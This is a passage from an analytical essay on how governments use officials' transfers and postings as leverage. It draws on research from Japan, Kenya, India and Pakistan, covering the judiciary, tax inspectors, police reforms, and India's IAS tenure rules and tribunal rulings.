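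Ramseyer and Rasmusen also looked at about 500 judges hired between 1959 and 1968. Members of the left-wing lawyers' group took about a year longer to reach their first supervisory post, which normally came after some 22 years. This result also depends on how it is calculated. *Measuring Judicial Independence Reconsidered* (2015) criticises a later version of the same argument for how it treats judges who never reached the post because they died, retired early or were still too junior. In the 2001 article, Ramseyer and Rasmusen left out some judges who had quit or died and counted the departure of others as a promotion, so some of the promotions in their data never happened. They argue that this approach makes discrimination harder to find.

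None of these tests would be convincing alone, but they use different groups of judges and their results agree, so ruling against the national government probably hurt a judge's career. It is less certain that politicians were responsible. Ramseyer and Rasmusen quote John Haley, a scholar of Japanese law, who took a different view. He held that politicians had long ignored the courts and that the judges who ran them had worked hard to keep them autonomous. Senior judges may have disciplined their juniors because they shared the government's views, or because they feared that bold rulings would provoke politicians to interfere.

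If Haley is right, the Secretariat used transfers for its own purposes, not the LDP's, but a junior judge who wanted a post in Tokyo would still have to please it or risk his career. The distinction matters for whether Japanese courts are free of party control, but it matters less for whether a scheduler can use transfers to influence decisions.

Judges may also have learned to avoid punishment. After the 1960s they issued few orders against government bodies. Published cases include 20 such orders from the 1970s and 17 from 1981 to 1997. Ramseyer and Rasmusen consider this a reasonable response to the penalties they found, though people may also have asked for fewer orders. If the judges were responding to the penalties, later records would show few punishments, as they would for land officers who always comply.

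In later work, Ramseyer and Rasmusen defended this way of managing judges, arguing that it makes rulings uniform and predictable, so people can settle disputes with fewer lawyers. They called its political drawbacks "trivial" because most cases have nothing to do with politics. The benefit in ordinary cases may well be large. But courts are supposed to restrain governments in the few cases where the government has a strong interest in the result, so the small number of such cases doesn't show that the drawbacks are minor.

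### Kenyan administrators

The Japanese evidence is mainly about what happened to judges after they ruled. In Kenya, presidents have also used postings to choose in advance who would decide. In *The Strategic Shuffle*, Hassan (2017) studied 8,000 appointments of local security officers in the 1990s, when the president faced competitive elections for the first time in decades. Officers could help him by intimidating his opponents, but only if they were willing.

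She found that the president posted officers from his own ethnic group to areas where the vote could go either way and kept officers from the opposition's groups out of those areas. Ethnicity indicated how much an officer expected to gain if the president won, and an officer who expected little would be less likely to break the law for him.

In a summary of Hassan's later book on Kenya since independence in 1963, Pearson and Hassan write that where the president needed to win people over, he sent officers with deep roots in the area, who would work on its behalf. Where he expected to use force, he tended to send outsiders, because officers with local roots would be unwilling to use it against their own communities. He sent the most loyal officers to the areas that mattered most to him.

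Rules against home postings are based on the idea that local ties are dangerous everywhere, but Kenya's presidents treated them as useful in some places and inconvenient in others. Moving an officer away from home can therefore prevent favouritism, but it can also remove someone who would have protected the public from the president. Both cases look the same in a count of officers serving outside their home areas.

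Control over postings also made it safer to employ people the president did not trust. According to Pearson and Hassan, presidents had to give jobs to supporters of rival politicians, who might otherwise have backed a coup. Presidents could then post those officials where they could do little harm, or move them before they became established. The power to transfer officials therefore seems to have influenced whom presidents were willing to hire, whereas Indian chief ministers don't choose whom the IAS hires.

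The records show where officers went but not what they did there. A president might also have had ordinary reasons to match officers to places, such as language or experience of a particular kind of conflict. Those reasons would explain some of the local postings, but they less easily explain why officers from opposition groups were kept out of areas where the vote was close.

A reshuffle in Kenya in May 2026 shows how hard it is to judge such moves when they happen. The interior ministry transferred four regional and 16 county commissioners, who coordinate the national government's work and help manage security in their areas. The ministry said it had considered the officers' strengths and experience and wanted to improve services, Muia (2026) reported in *LIST*. Radio Generation's *NCIC warns against hate speech after reshuffle redeploys county commissioners to Meru* (2026) describes how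 one commissioner's arrival in Meru County set off online comments that the national cohesion commission condemned as ethnic incitement. The commission called the posting routine, and it may well have been, but the ministry could have given the same reasons for a reshuffle meant to help the president.

### Rotation by rule and rotation by choice

Rotation weakens an official's ties to the people she deals with in a posting. If a scheduler chooses her next posting, rotation can also strengthen her tie to the scheduler. The repeated-dealing argument explains both effects. An official who moves every year has little time to build trust with a contractor, but she deals with the scheduler again at every move. At the next move, the scheduler can reward her for a favour or punish her for a refusal. Abbink's firms could no longer do this when they were randomly matched with a new partner each round.

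The power the scheduler gains depends on which parts of the transfer he chooses. The official in the earlier example values her present post at 100 and a remote post at 40. Suppose half of all posts are as good as hers and half are as bad as the remote one, so a post drawn by lot is worth 70 to her on average. Suppose also that the scheduler punishes nine out of ten refusals as severely as the system allows, and that officials who oblige him keep a good post whenever he can arrange it. The table shows how much she should expect to lose by refusing him a favour.

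| Date of the move | Next posting | Expected loss from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed by rule | Drawn by lot | 0 |
| Chosen by the scheduler | Drawn by lot | 27 |
| Fixed by rule | Chosen by the scheduler | 54 |
| Chosen by the scheduler | Chosen by the scheduler | 54 |

If she would lose 20 by doing the favour, she complies in every case except the first. A more scrupulous colleague, who would lose 50, complies only if the scheduler chooses the next posting. Fixing the date but leaving the destination open therefore does little to protect either of them, because the scheduler can still carry out his threat once the date arrives. In Japan, the Secretariat may have to wait up to three years for a judge's next move.

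The same distinction applies to smaller duties. A police station, for example, can follow a published rota, or the officer in charge can hand out the work each morning. Both arrangements can keep an officer from meeting the same people every day, but only the second lets a superior reward or punish her through the assignments.

A threat to move someone later is weaker if the person who decides the moves may soon lose office. By Iyer and Mani's figures, an Indian officer could expect a given chief minister to decide only about two of her moves, but a Japanese judge hired in 1960 could reasonably expect the same party to govern for most of his career. Ramseyer and Rasmusen argue that a party in that position has more reason to control judges, because it needn't fear that its opponents will soon use the same methods against it. The judge also has more reason to obey, since he can't hope that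 the next government will rescue his career.

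## When control over postings improves public service

An elected government needs some way of making officials carry out its policies. Voters can remove a chief minister who fails to build the roads he promised, but they can't remove the officers who should have built them. The chief minister can't dismiss those officers or cut their pay. If he couldn't transfer them either, an officer who disliked his policies or didn't want to work could ignore him until she retired. Transfers are therefore one of the few ways voters can influence what officials do.

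Politicians can use the threat of a transfer to enforce lawful instructions as well as improper ones, so whether the public gains depends on what they ask for. An officer who rigs a contract for a politician risks an investigation and a bad conscience, while one who visits more building sites at his request only has to work harder. Some officers who would refuse to rig anything will therefore do honest work under the same threat.

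### Employment projects under one politician or several

Politicians have a reason to ask for honest work if it wins them votes. *Politicians, Bureaucrats, and Development* (Gulzar and Pasquale, 2017) tests this on India's rural employment guarantee, the world's largest employment programme. Its most important local officials are Block Development Officers, who each run a block, a subdivision of a district.

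Block boundaries often don't match those of state legislators' constituencies. Of the 5,460 blocks in the study, 3,384 lay within one constituency. Two or more legislators shared each of the other 2,076, so an officer there answered to more than one politician.

A legislator who shares a block with another has less reason to press its officer. Suppose pressing the officer takes effort worth 6 to him and earns 10 in goodwill across the whole block. If he represents every voter there, he comes out 4 ahead. If he represents half of them, he earns only 5, which is less than the effort is worth, so he leaves it to the other legislator, who reasons the same way. Two legislators might still put more pressure on an officer in total than one would. Gulzar and Pasquale accept that they can't tell from theory alone which effect is larger.

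They compared villages within the same constituency, some in shared blocks and some in blocks with only one legislator. They also compared villages near either side of the boundaries between the two kinds of block, where population, schools and roads were similar. Delivery was about 10% better where the officer answered to a single politician. In one version of the analysis, shared blocks provided 11.5% fewer days of work and employed 9.6% fewer people. The average village was in a cluster with about 12,800 days of work, so a tenth is a substantial amount of paid labour.

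A small set of records from Kerala gives no sign that better officers simply prefer blocks with one politician. When officers there named a block they wanted to move to, 72% of the time it was one with more than one politician, which is close to the share of all posts in the records that were in such blocks (about 73%).

The study has no blocks without politicians, so it can't show that one politician is better than none. Officers in shared blocks may also have done worse because two legislators gave them conflicting instructions. But Gulzar and Pasquale found that the gap narrowed where politicians could claim credit for improvements. Conflicting instructions would not obviously produce this pattern, while it fits their view that legislators make an effort when they expect to benefit.

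The extra days of work also may not have gone to those who needed them most. During two months of fieldwork on the same programme in Rajasthan, Dasgupta (2016) repeatedly heard from low-level officials that political networks affected which projects won approval. A legislator who gets an officer to open more projects may also get her to open them in the villages that voted for him.

The result is stronger evidence for political oversight in general than for transfers. Legislators can press an officer in many ways, and the comparison doesn't measure how much of their influence came from having a say over her next posting.

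### Letting the best performers choose first

*Making Moves Matter* (Khan, Khwaja and Olken, 2019) reports a two-year experiment that tested postings directly with 525 property tax inspectors in Punjab, a Pakistani province of 110 million people.

Each inspector is responsible for a "circle", an area of 2,000 to 10,000 properties. He works out what each owner owes, sends the bills and handles disputes. The tax follows a formula, but the government depends on him for the facts that go into it, including which buildings exist. Many people believe that inspectors collude with owners to keep bills down. The department already moved about a third of its inspectors every year, through a process that Khan and colleagues describe as opaque and open to political influence.

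The researchers randomly divided the circles in each metropolitan area into groups of about ten, then used a public lottery to pick the groups that would take part. At the start of the tax year, inspectors in those groups learned that they would choose their next posts from the circles in their group in order of performance, with the best performer choosing first. Performance meant percentage growth in tax collected for half of these groups and growth in total tax assessed for the other half. Postings went on as before in the groups that were not picked.

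Inspectors had little reason to trust such a promise. To convince them, the department applied the rule immediately to two extra groups, using the previous year's results. It also kept every transfer within one metropolitan area, so nobody would have to move their family.

When people choose in turn, economists call the system a serial dictatorship, because each person's choice is final. Its great advantage for a manager is that people have no reason to misstate what they want. The table gives the preferences of three invented inspectors in a group with three circles.

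| Inspector | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asma | Bazaar | Canal | Fort |
| Bilal | Bazaar | Canal | Fort |
| Danish | Fort | Bazaar | Canal |

Asma gains nothing by putting Canal first on her list to be sure of getting it, even if she expects Bilal to outperform her. If he does, an honest list gets her Canal anyway. If she outperforms him, the false list gets her Canal when an honest one would have got her Bazaar.

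This holds for a group of any size. Asma's list affects only which of the remaining circles she gets, not her place in the queue or what the people ahead of her take, so she should always rank the circles in her true order of preference.

Danish gets Fort wherever he ranks, because neither of the other inspectors will take it before him, so extra effort won't improve his posting. Asma and Bilal have a reason to work hard, because they both want Bazaar and whichever of them performs better will get it.

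Suppose Asma values Bazaar at 100 and Canal at 60, and working harder would raise her chance of beating Bilal from 50% to 70%. The better chance is worth 0.2 × (100 − 60) = 8 to her, so she works harder if her dislike of the extra effort is less than 8 on the same scale. If Bilal's circle always grows much faster than hers, more effort barely changes her chance of winning, so neither has much reason to work harder.

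The real inspectors were between these cases. Just over half ranked their current circle first. Their rankings agreed only a little more than chance would produce. The average correlation between two inspectors in a group was 0.22, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation.

### What happened to tax revenue

In the first year, revenue was 5 log points (roughly 5%) higher in the groups under the scheme than in the others. In the second year, revenue was 9 log points (roughly 9%) higher in groups that joined the scheme for the first time. The margins of error are wide, at about 4 points either way for the first year and 8 for the second, but neither result is likely to be due to chance.

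Revenue in the comparison groups grew by 11.7% in the first year and 30.9% in the second, when the whole province revalued its properties. Under the scheme, revenue grew 41% faster than that in the first year and 30% faster in the second. Khan and colleagues give 41% as the second-year figure in their conclusion, but as the first-year figure in their results.

Nobody had yet moved under the scheme, so these gains came from the prospect of a better post. Apart from administration, the scheme cost the government no money. In an earlier trial in the same department, the three economists had paid inspectors and their assistants an average of 30 cents for every extra dollar collected. The payments raised revenue by 9.4 log points on average and by 12.9 in their most effective form, but nearly doubled the wages of tax staff.

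Inspectors raised the extra revenue mainly by enlarging the tax base, for instance by adding properties that were missing from the rolls. A property usually stays on the rolls once added, which helps explain why the effect outlasted the scheme. The researchers held a new lottery before the second year, so some groups took part once and others twice. The table compares their second-year revenue with that of groups that had never taken part.

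| Years in the scheme | Effect on second-year revenue (log points) |
|---|---|
| First year only | 10.9 |
| Second year only | 8.1 |
| Both years | 4.0 |

The figure for the second year only is a little lower than the 9 points above because this comparison covers more circles. The last figure is the sum of three separate estimates and is imprecise. A second consecutive year clearly produced no second gain, though the figure doesn't show that it did harm.

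There are several possible reasons. After one round, inspectors had seen who wanted which circle, and some, like Danish, may have realised they would get their favourite whatever they did. Others were new to their circles and may not have known where to look for untaxed buildings. Inspectors who had worked hard for a good post may have resented having to win it again a year later. Inspectors who knew a second year was coming were 14 percentage points more likely to ask to stay where they were. Khan and colleagues conclude that a government should use the method every few years rather than annually.

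They also tested whether inspectors with more to gain worked harder. They used past revenue and the inspectors' stated preferences to predict how much effort each would make. When predicted effort was one standard deviation higher, a typical gap between inspectors, the scheme raised revenue by a further 7.6 log points. But this result depends on the assumption that inspectors could predict one another's performance and knew little about one another's preferences. Under three other assumptions about what inspectors knew, the link was not statistically significant. The test therefore provides some evidence for the theory, but it is much weaker than the main experiment's evidence for the scheme.

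The scheme also changed where inspectors worked, because top performers chose circles with a larger tax base and fewer but more valuable properties. This suited the department, which would want its best inspectors where there was the most tax to collect.

Inspectors may have wanted those circles for the bribes they could take there. The irrigation engineers Wade described valued posts for this reason, and Khan and colleagues note that a scheme like theirs can draw on such income as a reward. An inspector would then collect tax diligently this year to win a circle where he could take more bribes next year. In Khan and colleagues' survey, bribes were a smaller share of property value in the circles that top performers wanted, but the difference was only marginally significant, and a smaller share of a more expensive building can still be a larger bribe.

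### Earning a way out of the barracks

*Improving Police Performance in Rajasthan, India* (Banerjee, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) describes how the state's police tried a looser version of the same idea. Officers there regard the reserve barracks as a punishment posting. In the barracks they handle riots, work at large events and protect important people, and most want to return to a police station. When the force began a crackdown on drunk driving, cash bonuses were not possible, so the researchers suggested rewarding officers with a move out of the barracks.

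The trial covered 123 police stations. Regular staff ran the sobriety checkpoints in 69 of them, chosen at random, and teams from the barracks ran them in the other 54. The barracks teams knew that good work would improve their chances of a regular posting, and that senior officers could use GPS trackers in their vehicles to see whether they had turned up.

Surveyors who visited the sites on scheduled nights found that station staff had held only 53% of their scheduled checkpoints. The rate for barracks teams was about 28 percentage points higher. At checkpoints that took place, barracks teams caught more than twice as many drunk drivers as station staff did. Over the whole project, they also brought more than twice as many to court. The court figures matter because an officer who stops a driver can let him go in exchange for a bribe.

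The promise of a transfer can't explain the whole difference, because only the barracks teams had GPS trackers and station staff had often worked a full day before the checkpoint began. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is far from a perfect test. Several districts reported transferring officers as promised, but the researchers had no detailed personnel records to confirm it. The checkpoint results rest on the working paper, because the article that Banerjee, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2021) later published under the same title leaves out the checkpoints and covers an earlier trial of reforms such as a freeze on transfers.

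### What a rule takes away from the superior

A minister who sends an awkward official to a remote district is also using postings as an incentive. The inspectors in Punjab were in a different position because they knew the measure and the rule before the year began, and no superior could change the outcome at the end.

If a politician asks one of these inspectors to leave a friend's shopping centre off the tax rolls, the inspector could lose his circle for refusing under the department's usual system. Under the scheme, he collects more revenue and gets a better place in the queue if he refuses than if he grants the favour. The politician might find some other way to hurt him, but can no longer do it through his next posting.

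In the comparison groups, which lacked that protection, the department went on moving people as it always had, with room for political influence. The experiment therefore compared postings by rule with postings by discretion, and inspectors collected more under the rule. This is good evidence that postings can motivate officials, but it doesn't support letting politicians decide who gets them.

The Rajasthan police kept more discretion. Senior officers had an objective record of attendance and of how many drivers had gone to court, but had promised only in general terms that performance would count. If a team caught an important person's relative, its superiors could still leave it in the barracks and give another reason.

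A strict rule also stops honest managers from sending people where they are most needed. In Punjab, the best inspectors wanted the circles where the department had most to gain from them, but the best teachers in a school system may want to avoid the poorest schools. A rule that let them choose first would then take them away from the pupils who need them most. Khan and colleagues suggest that a government could limit the posts on offer, but someone would have to set those limits.

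### Who chooses the measure

An official who chooses how to measure performance can influence who wins, even with no say over individual postings. Suppose tax collection rises from 100 million rupees to 110 million in Asma's circle, and from 40 million to 46 million in Bilal's. Bilal wins on percentage growth, by 15% to 10%, but Asma wins on the amount of extra revenue, by 10 million rupees to 6 million. Both measures sound reasonable, and a director who wanted to favour Asma could announce the second one a year in advance.

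He would need some idea of how the two circles were likely to do, which is easy to get. In Punjab, the previous year's revenue was the main predictor of an inspector's results, and the figures were public. The department also changed one of its measures between the two years, counting assessed tax before exemptions instead of after them to make the measure simpler. There is no sign that it meant to help anyone, but a department that can revise the measure every year has a regular opportunity to help someone.

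An inspector's chance of getting the circle he wants also depends on who else is in his group, and it is poor if nine stronger colleagues are competing for the same circle. The researchers formed the groups at random, but a department running the scheme itself could choose who goes in each one.

Someone also has to check the results. Inspectors in Punjab reported their own collections, so they could have inflated the figures to improve their rank. In their earlier trial, the researchers compared such reports with bank records of payments and found no significant discrepancy. Without such an independent check, a superior could gain power over inspectors by deciding whose figures to question.

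Tax collection suits this method unusually well, because revenue is easy to count and close to what the government wants from an inspector. Most officials have several duties, some of them hard to count. Banerjee and colleagues cite the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom, who argued in 1991 that rewarding measured work draws effort away from unmeasured work. If a state ranked its district officers by the number of roads they completed, they would spend less time on land disputes and flood relief.

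Policing has a further difficulty, which the same paper takes from the economist Prendergast. A burglar whom the police never chased knows best that they did a poor job, but he won't complain. Complaints therefore reveal more about officers who do too much than about those who do too little. Prendergast found that Los Angeles officers sharply reduced their efforts against crime after outsiders began to oversee them.

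Judges are harder still to rank. The number of cases each judge decides is easy to count, but ranking judges by it rewards haste. Court administrators could instead rank them by the share of their rulings that higher courts overturn, announce this measure years ahead and apply it without exception. Junior judges who wanted a post in Tokyo would then have good reason to rule as senior judges would, even though nobody had chosen where to send them.

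## Rules that limit the power to transfer

In the Punjab experiment, the tax department used a ranking to decide where inspectors went. Most Indian reforms have been milder. Chief ministers still choose officers' postings, but rules now cover how long an officer should stay, whom the government must consult and what it must put in writing.

The current rules for the IAS grew out of a petition by retired civil servants. They wanted an independent board to advise on transfers, a fixed term in each post, and a requirement that officials record the instructions they received, including those from politicians and business people. Two judges of the Supreme Court of India ruled on the petition in October 2013, in *T.S.R. Subramanian & Ors. Versus Union of India & Ors*.

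### What the Supreme Court ordered

The judges found that state governments often moved officers "at the whims and fancies of the executive head". They gave the central and state governments three months to set a minimum term, but did not say how long it should be. The central government set a two-year minimum in rules it issued in January 2014, as a government answer in the Parliament of India explains. ThePrint's *120 'premature' transfers in a year* (2026) wrongly credits that minimum to the court. Thirteen state or joint cadres had a two-year minimum on paper before the judgment.

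The petitioners did worse on their request for an independent board. The central government objected to giving anyone outside government a role in transfers. The states feared that a board would intrude on the work of ministers, who answer to the voters, and leave officials reporting to two authorities. The judges held that retired people, however eminent, should not guide transfers unless a legislature passed a law allowing it. They ordered governments to set up boards of senior serving officers instead, and said that politicians could overrule a board if they recorded their reasons.

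The Hota Committee, a 2004 government inquiry quoted in the judgment, found that several states had already created such boards by executive order and that most of the boards had "merely formalized the wishes of their Chief Ministers". The committee wanted a stronger system, set out in law. A designated officer would hold a quick inquiry before any early transfer, and a civil servant who still thought the move unjustified could complain to a three-member ombudsman with the power to award damages. The court ordered a board and written reasons, but no inquiry, ombudsman or damages.

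The judges told the states to adopt a conduct rule on instructions that already applied to IAS officers. Under the rule, a superior's directions should normally be in writing, and an officer who receives an oral order should ask the superior to confirm it in writing. The judges warned that an officer who acts on an unrecorded order cannot later claim that the decision was someone else's.

Such records could help an officer prove bad faith, which Royappa failed to do in 1973. If an officer records and refuses a minister's request for a favour in May, and the government transfers her in June, a court has some evidence of the motive. But she would first have to ask the minister to confirm an improper demand in writing, knowing that he may influence her next posting. An officer too frightened to refuse the favour is unlikely to do that. The conduct rule also covers only official superiors, so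 it does not apply to a legislator who telephones on behalf of a friend.

The petitioners had relied on an earlier attempt by the same court to protect the police, *Prakash Singh v. Union of India* (2006). According to ThePrint, that judgment required states to choose their police chief from three senior officers shortlisted by the Union Public Service Commission, and to keep the chief in post for at least two years. *Can Institutions be Reformed from Within?*, by Banerjee, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, notes that no state had fully complied by 2011. A retired IAS officer told ThePrint that police chiefs still have to work as chief ministers want.

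### The rules of 2014 and 2016

Accounts of the IAS rules give different dates because the central government issued them in 2014 and rewrote part of them in 2016. The Department of Personnel and Training's *Indian Administrative Service (Cadre) Amendment Rules, 2014* introduced the two-year minimum tenure across the service and required a civil services board in every state. Its *Indian Administrative Service (Cadre) Second Amendment Rules, 2016* kept both but weakened the procedure for early transfers.

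| | Rules of January 2014 | Rules of April 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Justification for an early transfer | Board must ask the department for a detailed one | Board may ask for information |
| The officer's own views | Board must obtain them | No requirement |
| Before recommending an early transfer | Board must be satisfied of the reasons | No requirement |
| Report to the central government | Every quarter, with the officers concerned and the reasons | Every year, with meeting dates, number of transfers, terms served and whether the state followed the rules |
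| Publication of the report | No requirement | On a public website |
| Government's power over the board's advice | May reject it, with written reasons | May amend, modify or reject it, with written reasons |

The most important change is that since 2016 the board has had no duty to hear from an officer whom the government wants to move early, or to test the department's reasons for moving her. Under the 2014 rules, she could at least put her case to the board and answer those reasons. The public report is an improvement, but its form has no column for the reason behind each transfer, only one for "remarks, if any".

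The board is also weak because all three members work under the chief minister, whose proposals they review, and he can have them transferred too. The chief secretary chairs the board, and the other two members are another very senior official and the head of the state's personnel department. Royappa was acting as chief secretary when his government gave him another post.

By contrast, the Second Administrative Reforms Commission had wanted outsiders to decide how long officers should stay in each post. For the central government, it proposed a five-member authority nominated by a committee of the prime minister and the leader of the opposition. The authority's decisions on tenure would bind the government, and it would report to Parliament on how long officers actually stayed. The commission wanted similar bodies in the states. A chief minister could not have moved their members to worse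 posts for disagreeing with him.

The minimum term ends without a decision by the board when the government promotes an officer or sends her out of the state. For posts outside the service's official list, the state can set any term.

Even if governments always respected the two-year minimum, it would limit only when they could transfer an officer. A state government that lasts five years could still choose every officer's next posting at least twice.

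A minimum term does more to protect the work an officer has begun. An officer who blocks a suspicious land deal could stay long enough to defend the decision. A politician who wants the deal approved this year gains little from the power to move her next year. He can't replace her in time, though he may still be able to frighten her into approving it.

### How Haryana kept to the paperwork

In 2025 Haryana issued 17 lists of transfers. According to ThePrint, they included 120 transfers of IAS officers who had not completed two years in their posts. ThePrint also reported that the state's civil services board gave the same reason for all 120, "Administrative exigencies and public interest."

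On 12 June the government moved 30 officers, 22 of whom had held their posts for less than two years. On 30 November it moved another 20, of whom 18 left early. In total, four out of five officers on these lists were transferred early. One had been in charge of the department for village councils for just over a month before being moved.

Some of these moves were probably made for good reasons, perhaps to fill a vacancy or replace someone who was doing badly. But the phrase would also fit the removal of an officer who had refused a minister a favour, so nobody reading the report can tell the two apart. Written reasons restrain a government only if they are specific enough to check and if giving false ones has consequences.

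The rules don't require either. They let the board recommend an early transfer in any circumstances it thinks fit, and they let the government overrule the board if it records a reason. They don't define what counts as a good reason. ThePrint says Haryana "shredded" the rules on tenure. The state certainly defeated their purpose, but it may have broken very few of them. A retired officer told ThePrint that the central personnel department could take no action after receiving the report.

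The report did make early transfers easy to count, so a newspaper could give the exact number without reconstructing hundreds of careers. Mehta wants states to go further and publish every early transfer order with its justification, and to face penalties for arbitrary ones. *When Transfers Become An Industry* (Tomar, 2026) proposes that auditors examine the reasons. Either change would make it riskier to justify a transfer with a stock phrase.

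Other states also moved many officers. Mehta reports that in June 2025 Rajasthan transferred 62 IAS officers, including 11 district heads, and Tamil Nadu transferred 55 in what it called a performance-driven exercise. In Telangana, four people headed the municipal administration department within a year. The Rajasthan and Tamil Nadu totals don't show how many officers left early, so they can't be compared directly with Haryana's 120.

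Average tenures need the same care. Mehta cites a 2024 study in which officers in district posts stayed an average of 2.7 years in Kerala and 1.3 years in Uttar Pradesh. But Kerala's officers have claimed that they spend less than a year in a post on average, according to Indian Mandarins (2023). Both could be true if Kerala leaves its district officers in place while reshuffling those in the state capital. According to Basu and Majumdar, the most senior officers there stay only 10 months on average.

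Minimum terms raise a different problem in Himachal Pradesh, where teachers, doctors and engineers are supposed to spend three years in remote areas but those with political connections can leave early. Tomar reports that the state has now tightened the rule so that occasional spells of extra duty no longer count towards the three years. Politicians who can arrange exceptions can offer early transfers as favours, and a strict minimum term would prevent this.

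### What the Kerala tribunal could and couldn't stop

Officers in Kerala used the same rules to challenge their government in court. In November 2023 their association and two senior officers, one of them B. Ashok, won an interim order from the Central Administrative Tribunal, which hears disputes over the service conditions of government employees. The order barred the state from appointing or transferring IAS officers without a recommendation from the civil services board. Onmanorama's *Tribunal asks Pinarayi government to stop arbitrary transfers of IAS officers* (2023) described it as a big win for the officers. According to Udayavani, the tribunal noted that the government had not explained why the board had never met to consider the transfers.

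The Kerala officers won because the rules had changed what they needed to prove. They only had to show that a required meeting had not taken place, which is much easier than proving why a chief minister moved an officer, as Royappa had to do in his own case.

The dispute continued for more than two years. Mehta writes that the interim order forced the state to reinstate some officers. The state also tried to move Ashok out of the Agriculture Department, first to chair a commission on local government, then to head a transport finance corporation, and finally to run the department for personnel and administrative reforms. The tribunal quashed all three transfers, according to Kerala Kaumudi.

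In March 2026 the tribunal ordered the state to follow the 2014 rules strictly. It also held that the state could not put people from outside the service in IAS posts, as Kerala Kaumudi's *Setback for govt; CAT intervenes in transfer of IAS officers* (2026) reports. The government had to consult the board even about officers who had completed their minimum term, according to Kerala Kaumudi's *Setback for government*. That extended the board's role to the choice of an officer's next post, which the two-year minimum does not limit.

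The same month, the government again appointed a police officer as excise commissioner, and the IAS association planned to accuse it of contempt of court. The government also moved Ashok to the department for former soldiers.

The tribunal's rulings delayed Ashok's removal, but he had to keep going to court and eventually lost his post. The tribunal can cancel a transfer that the board never considered. But if the board meets and its three members recommend the move their chief minister wants, the government has followed the procedure, and an officer who objects must again prove bad faith.

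How much a court weakens a threat depends on how often it reverses transfers. In the earlier example, an official expected to lose 54 by refusing a favour, because nine refusals in ten brought a transfer that left her 60 worse off. If a tribunal cancels a share r of those transfers, and going to court costs her nothing, her expected loss becomes

54 × (1 − r).

An official who would lose 20 by doing the favour will now refuse only if the tribunal cancels more than 63% of such transfers. A more scrupulous colleague, who would lose 50, will refuse if it cancels more than about 7%. So occasional wins in court mostly help officers who were already close to refusing. Legal fees and months of waiting raise both thresholds. An association of senior administrators could help Ashok with these, but a land officer in a small town may have to manage alone.

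### Freezing transfers in Rajasthan's police

An experiment with the Rajasthan police tested two restrictions on superiors, a freeze on transfers and a public rota for daily duties. In 2005 the head of the state's police asked researchers to help find reforms to improve the force's work and reputation. His senior officers chose most of the measures, drawing on reports by national police commissions. One commission had called the threat of transfer "the most potent weapon in the hands of politicians" for bending the police to their will.

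The trial covered 162 police stations in 11 districts with almost 8 million people. Banerjee and colleagues randomly assigned the stations to different combinations of reforms. At 125 stations, the force was supposed to stop all administrative transfers for at least two years, except in documented cases of misconduct. Forty of these stations had only the freeze and training for some staff. The rest also had the duty rota, civilian observers or both.

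To check whether the freeze reduced transfers, the researchers compared staff lists from the beginning and end of the project. About 32% of staff in comparison stations had left by the end, compared with 21% in stations with the freeze. The freeze therefore prevented about a third of transfers, and the difference is too large to put down to chance. The effect was clearest among constables, the lowest rank, of whom 29% left comparison stations and 17% left stations with the freeze. Among inspectors the figures were 60% and 44%, but there were too few inspectors to be sure that the freeze made any difference.

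The freeze worked as well as it did because a senior officer at headquarters had to approve each transfer. Some transfers still went through because politicians and people lower in the force kept asking for exceptions, and headquarters sometimes gave in.

The benefit to the public is less clear. Surveyors posing as victims of petty crime tried to report it at each station, and the freeze did not make the police more likely to register their cases. In stations with only the freeze, real victims' satisfaction was higher by 14 to 28 percentage points, depending on the method, but only the larger estimate was clearly distinguishable from zero. In stations that had every reform, including the freeze, their satisfaction did not change.

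People were also less afraid of the police where transfers had stopped. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that residents got to know officers who stayed longer. Fear did not fall where stations combined the freeze with the duty rota, and the researchers think rotation may have cut officers' ties to a neighbourhood. But fear fell about as much where stations had all the reforms, including the rota, as where they had the freeze alone. The rota is therefore an unlikely explanation, and some of these differences may be due to chance.

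These mixed results explain why accounts of the freeze disagree. In their early working paper, Banerjee and colleagues called it effective because transfers had fallen, victims were more satisfied and fewer people feared the police. In their 2021 article, they applied a stricter standard to much the same evidence. They described the freeze as far from complete and concluded that only training and the visits by disguised surveyors had robust effects.

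J-PAL's *Police Performance and Public Perception in Rajasthan, India*, a summary by the research centre that ran the study, says at the top that the freeze had no detectable impact, but further down that it reduced fear of the police by 13 to 24 percentage points. The article gives that reduction as 0.13 to 0.24 standard deviations, which is a small effect on a combined score, not a change in the share of people who were afraid.

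The rule prevented a third of transfers, so "ineffective" is too harsh a description. But the experiment did not test whether officers with more secure postings found it easier to refuse politicians. Senior officers had ruled out reforms aimed at corruption because they thought such reforms were politically sensitive and unlikely to work.

### A duty rota that existed mainly on the wall

A police station chief normally decides who guards a building, who patrols at night and who gets leave. Constables and senior officers complained that chiefs gave pleasant work and holidays to a few favourites. In 60 stations, a rota limited the chief's power. He was supposed to rotate everyone through all the duties on a written schedule, post it in a public place, and give everyone except himself a day off every eight days. Small stations could extend the interval to fifteen days.

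Most stations with the reform complied on paper. About 91% could produce a duty roster when surveyors asked, and 84% reported having a rotating day off. On surprise visits, surveyors also picked two constables at random and interviewed them separately. The table compares the constables' answers and the surveyors' check of the wall with results from stations without the reform.

| What surveyors found | Stations with the rota | Other stations |
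|---|---|---|
| Roster posted on the wall | 58% | 39% |
| Constables who knew their next duty | 50% | 41% |
| Days on current duty, last visit | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Days since last day off, first visit | 21 | 29 |
| Days since last day off, last visit | 32 | 30 |

If chiefs had given every constable a day off every eight days, constables would have had their last day off about four days before a visit, on average. Even at the first visit, the actual average was five times that, and by the fourth visit the reform had stopped making any difference. Constables changed duties every few days with or without the rota, so nobody could have told from a count of rotations whether the chief was still choosing who did what.

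Whether constables knew what they would do next is a better sign of whether chiefs followed the rota. The rota made constables somewhat more likely to know, and the effect grew over time. But half still did not know, when nearly all should have if chiefs had been following a posted schedule.

Station chiefs had good reason to resist the rota. They could not raise anyone's pay, and promotion depended mainly on seniority and examinations, so duties and leave were among the few rewards they controlled. The rota took away that control and gave chiefs nothing in return, not even a day off. Their control may have partly served the public, since a chief with no rewards to offer may struggle to get a tired constable to go on night patrol. But chiefs could keep it by ignoring the rota, and their superiors would still see near-complete compliance because they relied on the stations' own records.

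The main difference between the rota and the freeze was that a station chief needed a signature from headquarters to transfer a constable, but needed nobody's permission to depart from the rota. Constables could see when he departed from it, but they depended on him for their next day off.

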